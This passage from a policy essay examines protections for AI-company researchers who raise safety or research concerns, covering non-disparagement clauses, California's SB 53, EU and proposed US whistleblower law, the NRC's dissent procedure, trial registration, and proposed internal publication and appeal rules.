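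Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. American bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. They can demand a national bank's records and question its officers under oath, and their agency can fine the bank or order it to change its behaviour. The bank can't make them leave over an unfavourable report. Bills in Congress would give government evaluators inside AI companies somewhat similar legal standing.

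METR can't force Anthropic to change anything, but it can tell customers, investors and legislators what it thinks is wrong. If Anthropic ever ended the arrangement, it would have to explain to them why METR had left. Bank examiners, by contrast, must keep most of what they find confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had the power to force changes but used it too slowly, and depositors couldn't read the warnings.

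## Legal protections and formal channels for researchers who disagree

A researcher who notices a problem that an embedded evaluator doesn't ask about needs a way to report it without losing her job. If she wants to publish it and the company refuses, she needs a way to contest that decision. Lawmakers have so far worked almost entirely on reporting.

### Leaving and speaking out

OpenAI used to make departing staff choose between criticising the company and keeping their vested equity. When Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign its non-disparagement clause in 2024, he understood that he would lose his equity in 60 days, according to his statement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024). Vested equity is pay that the employee has already earned, unlike the extra money many employers offer leavers in return for silence.

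After Vox published the documents that May, OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit paperwork and told former staff it was releasing them from the promise, unless the promise had been mutual. Mowshowitz was unimpressed because he understood OpenAI to be saying only that it didn't intend to enforce the old agreements.

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help them, because it deals with illegal acts and many of the risks they worried about were legal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

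- The company won't forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
- Current and former staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- The company supports open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- The company won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

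Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), Casey Newton noted that the group made hardly any specific allegations, perhaps because their confidentiality agreements forbade it.

The last principle was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they thought it right, which could be dangerous. He said staff had always been free to talk about risk in public if they didn't reveal confidential information. But the signatories had accepted that concerns should go through an adequate anonymous process once one existed, so a company could have avoided most such disclosures by creating one.

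OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline and in October 2024 published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements with some departing employees, though its co-founder Sam McCandlish said it had never tied them to vested equity. In July 2024 he said the company was removing them from its standard agreements and wouldn't enforce old ones against people with safety concerns. Google acted much later and changed only new contracts. None of these companies is known to have accepted the fourth principle.

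Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than the letter. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and more than 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had spent three years at the two companies combined, though Fortune's headline attributes all three to Anthropic. He told Axios (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI.

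Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, which makes it easier to believe that he was sincere but doesn't make his forecast more accurate. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. He was warning about where the industry was heading and didn't accuse Anthropic of burying a particular finding.

The warning still had political effects. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that the resignation was the main motive for Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill. Coxon could speak without legal protection because he had already quit and his argument didn't depend on a secret document. A researcher who wants to keep her job and whose warning depends on such a document is in a much weaker position.

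### California's law

Suppose three researchers at a Californian AI company each make an unwelcome discovery, and their managers tell them to drop it. A biologist finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A statistician finds that the company's hiring software marks women down. An economist finds signs in the usage logs that customers will soon stop hiring junior accountants.

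The biologist can use SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, protects reports of "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
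- by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

The biologist needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, but she doesn't have to prove it. The law then protects her if she tells the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her boss, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. It doesn't protect her if she tells a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR.

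SB 53 also covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A software engineer who found the virus problem while fixing something else probably wouldn't qualify. He could still use an older California law that protects any employee who reports a legal violation, including a breach of SB 53's safety rules. That law doesn't cover reports of dangers that are legal.

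SB 53 makes retaliation easier for covered employees to prove. The employee has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief before the trial and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten her colleagues. If the employee wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

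In a January 2026 case, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company said that it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns had nothing to do with it. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody can prove retaliation in a case like this, which suggests why the burden of proof matters. SB 53 would put more of that burden on the company, but only for a covered report, and her concerns don't seem to involve a risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

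Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report catastrophic risks anonymously inside the company. The person who reports gets monthly updates. Officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except for anyone accused in a report, who isn't shown it. If Morrison and Milliken are right that bad news tends not to reach senior management, this could be SB 53's most useful provision. The public will learn less, because reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests, though from January 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregated information about them every year.

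Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to a California Assembly bill analysis. Luskin (2025) criticises the resulting law in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights.

SB 53 does not protect the statistician or the economist. The older law protects the statistician if she reasonably believes that the hiring software breaks discrimination law. It would not protect her if she had instead found that a chatbot steers girls away from engineering, because that may well be legal. The older law does not protect the economist either, because a company is allowed to sell software that reduces its customers' need for accountants.

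### European law and the bills in Congress

Since August 2026 the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Staff can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities, and the European Commission opened an anonymous channel for AI reports in November 2025. If someone shows that she reported a breach and was then treated badly, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for the treatment.

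The directive also protects some disclosures to the public, which SB 53 doesn't. A researcher can go public if she has reported to the authorities and they haven't acted in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, so if the biologist worked in Europe, she could probably report that her company had ignored the virus problem. The Act also classes hiring software as high-risk and requires its developers to check their data for bias. That would help the statistician, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties. The economist could argue that mass unemployment is a systemic risk to society, but the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, so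 relying on that argument would be very risky for her.

DeepMind's London staff are covered by British law instead. It protects reports of danger to anyone's health or safety, with no minimum number of victims, and voids any contract term that would prevent such a report. Google's clause against criticism therefore can't legally stop a researcher from making one, though she may not know this.

The United States still has no federal law written for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a bill tracker updated in June 2026, shows no action since the Senate referred the bill to a committee. That June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December,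 and it wasn't clear whether the amendment would survive.

The proposed Act is broader than SB 53 in several ways. It would protect all employees and independent contractors, including former ones, who report any "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or who report that a company broke federal law while developing or using AI. A company that retaliated would have to reinstate the employee and pay double the lost wages.

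Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify gaps. To be protected when reporting a danger, an employee must also show a "failure to appropriately respond" to it. If the biologist's company had run one extra test and launched the model anyway, it could argue that it had responded. The bill doesn't cover breaches of state law, staff of outside evaluators, or disclosures to the public. It also doesn't mention equity, and courts disagree about how to treat unvested shares. If the biologist earned $300,000 a year, held $1 million in unvested shares and spent a year out of work before winning her case, she would have lost $1.3 million. A court that ignored the shares would award her $600,000.

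Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, has proposed giving whistleblowers part of any penalty that an AI company pays after a reported violation, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays up to 30% under a similar scheme. But SB 53's largest penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, much less than the $2 million in shares that Kokotajlo put at risk. Menin's proposal would also pay nothing to a researcher whose finding involves no violation.

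Congress's broader bills on advanced AI have not consistently included whistleblower protections. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, included industry-wide protections that employees couldn't sign away. Its successor in July, the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden parts of SB 53 but contained "not one word" of these protections, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups sent Senate leaders its minimum demands for a federal law. The letter, published by ARI (2026), mentions whistleblower protection outside those demands, as one of several other measures that deserve attention.

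By December the three main proposals were a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them without mentioning whistleblowers, which suggests that whistleblower protection isn't a main feature of any. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would probably survive. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The biologist could then talk to an official on site, but she would also need a law to protect her if she did.

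The table shows how the three researchers would fare.

| | Virus risk | Biased hiring software | Likely job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protected, if such risks are part of her job | No | No |
| California's older law | Only if the company has broken a law | Only if the bias is illegal | No |
| EU directive | Protected, if the company has breached the AI Act | Only if it breaches the AI Act or another covered law | Very unlikely |
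| Proposed federal Act | Protected, if the company failed to respond properly | Only if it breaks federal law or endangers the public | No |

Widening these laws would not easily fix the last column. If any economist could sue after her manager cancelled a study, courts would have to decide which research a company ought to do. The statistician and the economist would benefit more from rules about how the company handles their work.

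### Company hotlines

Companies have their own channels for complaints. OpenAI's published policy lets staff report to a manager, human resources, the legal team or an anonymous "Integrity Line". It bars retaliation and confirms that confidentiality agreements don't stop anyone from reporting to the government. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven AI companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

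Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. It promised them protection from retaliation and a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. The officer also had to update the board regularly on serious cases. The channel covered only breaches of the safety policy, so an economist could not have used it to complain about a stalled study.

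Google and Meta bar retaliation in their codes of conduct. Because they are publicly traded, US law also requires a committee of their directors to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. That requirement doesn't extend to research findings, so a Google researcher who finds that Gemini is biased has no similar legal route to the board.

None of these documents commits the company to publishing how many reports it receives or what it does about them. Staff therefore can't tell whether a hotline works, and research on employee silence suggests that many will assume it doesn't. Well-known bad experiences can also discourage reporting. Leopold Aschenbrenner said that human resources gave him an official warning for sharing his security memo with OpenAI's board. OpenAI disputes his account of his dismissal, but anyone who believes him has reason to avoid going to the board, regardless of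 the protections in the policy.

Hotlines also suit misconduct better than scientific disagreement. The people who answer them can find out whether a manager falsified an expense claim, but a company needs independent experts to judge whether a simulated-annealing program beats AlphaChip.

### How the US nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has had a procedure for professional disagreement since 1980. Before the agency settles a position, an employee can refuse to endorse the document and attach her reasons, and managers must answer in writing. If she disagrees with a position that the agency has already adopted, she can file a "differing professional opinion":

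1. She tries to settle the matter informally, then submits a written statement of the agency's position, why she thinks it is wrong and what could happen as a result.
2. A programme manager outside her chain of command checks that the case qualifies.
3. A senior official appoints a panel, usually of three people who didn't work on the original decision. She can suggest names, and one of her candidates normally serves.
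4. The panel interviews her, agrees a summary of her concerns with her and writes a report with recommendations.
5. The senior official decides the case in writing.
6. She can appeal to a higher official, usually the agency's executive director.
7. The NRC publishes a summary of the outcome, and she can ask it to release the file.

Michael Peck, an inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) procedure for dissent in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its operator showed that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and the executive director rejected his appeal in 2014. But unlike Satrajit Chatterjee at Google, Peck got a reasoned answer, and outsiders could read both his argument and the NRC's reply.

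The procedure can be slow when the agency doesn't want to reopen a question. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, raised concerns in the early 1990s about cracked tubes in reactors' steam generators. The agency didn't get a thorough independent review until 2001, a year after a tube failed at the Indian Point plant near New York. The NRC's advisory committee of outside experts did the review, supporting some of his concerns and rejecting others.

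In 2016 seven NRC engineers avoided the procedure altogether and filed a public petition as private citizens, because they were worried about an electrical fault that could disable safety equipment. An NRC study published in 2018 found that some employees who had used the agency's formal channels for dissent believed that doing so had harmed their careers. These reports don't prove that dissent caused the harm, but they discourage other people from dissenting either way. A written ban on retaliation evidently doesn't prevent the informal punishment that Milliken and her co-authors described.

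The biologist, the statistician and the economist could all use a procedure like this at an AI company, because it doesn't require illegal conduct or a minimum number of deaths. But the economist would need it to cover decisions about which studies to do and publish, because otherwise the company might reply that it had no official position on accountants for her to dispute.

### Publication rules in government science and medicine

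American government scientists have had some protection from interference by press officers since 2010. That December, John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, told federal agencies that public affairs staff may never ask or direct scientists to alter their findings. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further in 2012 and prohibited all employees, including its leaders, from suppressing or altering scientific findings or impeding their timely release.

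If Google had had such a rule in 2020, its managers could still have corrected a legal term, but telling researchers to "strike a positive tone" would have been much harder to defend. All three hypothetical researchers would benefit, but a rule against altering findings doesn't oblige an employer to commission a study, so the economist could still lose her project before she had any findings.

How well these rules work depends on who enforces them. When the EPA's inspector general surveyed staff in 2018, after a change of president, 57% of those who felt able to judge were dissatisfied with how the agency released scientific information to the public. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to replace the integrity policies written under President Biden, and put political appointees in charge of judging alleged violations. An AI company would have a similar conflict of interest if its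 head of communications enforced a rule against interference by the communications team.

Medicine relies less on a manager's goodwill, because researchers have to announce a trial before they know the result. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that weren't registered before the first patient joined. A 2007 US law also requires the results of many trials to be posted on a public website, usually within a year of the trial finishing.

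Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large heart-treatment trials funded by one US government institute. Before trial registration became the rule in 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit. Afterwards, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. Trials may have changed in other ways too, but one would expect such a drop if researchers could no longer choose their main result after seeing the data.

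Compliance is poor when nobody enforces the rules. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 law. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The government could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but had never done so when the study appeared in 2020. Still, anyone can see which trials are missing, as Turner's team did with antidepressants. Even if AI companies often ignored a similar register, the public would know more about their research than it does now.

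### Rules that AI companies could adopt

An AI company could borrow from all of these by requiring reviewers who refuse a paper or demand a substantial change to give their names and reasons in writing. Reviewers would have to say whether the problem is secrecy, security, privacy, law or quality, and which passages cause it. Timnit Gebru asked Google for roughly this in 2020.

The company could also set a deadline, say 30 days, after which the researcher may submit the paper unless a reviewer has objected in writing. Legal, communications and scientific reviewers should work at the same time, since three consecutive 30-day reviews would take three months. A security objection could lapse after 90 days unless an outside expert renews it.

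If a researcher thinks the company's refusal to approve her paper is unfair, she could appeal to a panel of three. She and the company would each choose one member, and those two would choose the third. No member should report to an executive whose work or reputation is at stake. The panel could approve the paper, uphold the refusal or order a version without the sensitive details.

The company would need to write these rights into employment contracts. Otherwise it could withdraw them in the first difficult case, and the researcher could not enforce them.

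Appeals wouldn't help the economist if her manager never let her begin. To help her, the company would have to register studies when researchers propose them, before anyone knows the results. An outside organisation could hold the list, with each study's question, planned method, date and the manager's decision. After a year or two, it would publish each entry and note whether the study had appeared. Suppose researchers proposed 40 studies of job losses and 40 of productivity, and the company published 4 on job losses and 25 on productivity. The company would have to explain the difference, though the reason could be innocent.

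Registering studies in advance is harder for AI research than for drug trials. A drug company can't know how patients will respond before it recruits them, but ChatGPT's logs already exist, so a researcher could look at the results first and register only the studies with favorable ones. To guard against this, the company could automatically record who searched the logs and when, and an auditor could compare those searches with the register. Small exploratory searches would need an exemption, or researchers would spend too much time filling in forms.

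The biologist would gain the least from these rules, because a publication deadline shouldn't apply to instructions for making a virus. She mainly needs to reach someone who can stop the launch. But an appeal could let her publish that the model failed its safety test, without the details of how it failed.

### Secrets, security and weak research

Companies can reasonably object that a register of proposed studies could show competitors what they are working on. Sealing the entries for a year or two would reduce that risk, and the register's outside keeper could sign a confidentiality agreement. Drug companies already register trials that their rivals can read, but they usually have patents, while an AI company often can't stop a competitor from copying a training method once it is known. The register should therefore exclude research on how to build better models and concentrate on studies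 of how products affect people.

Security is a stronger objection. Achiam was right that one researcher's judgement is a poor safeguard for dangerous information, and an appeal panel could make mistakes too. A company could require the panel to agree unanimously before releasing details of an attack or a weapon. Security would not justify holding back the statistician's paper, because a report that software marks women down doesn't help anyone attack the software.

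Managers may also fear having to put the company's name on weak research. They could instead let the researcher publish with a note that the company disagrees, as Google could have done with Chatterjee's rebuttal.

Appeals needn't take much time. If a company reviews 500 papers a year and refuses 5%, and researchers appeal half of those refusals, the panel will have about 12 cases. If three panel members each spend 20 hours on a case, that makes 720 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job. The total would rise if researchers appealed every minor wording change, so the panel should hear only appeals against refusals and changes to the findings.

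The hardest objection to answer is that companies might do less research, a risk that Meta's lawsuits also raise. Plaintiffs' lawyers would demand the register of proposals and the written reasons for each refusal, and legal privilege might not protect these records. The register would at least show that the number of proposals had fallen, but it couldn't force anyone to propose more. No rule like the one for new medicines requires an AI company to study bias or job losses before it releases a chatbot worldwide.
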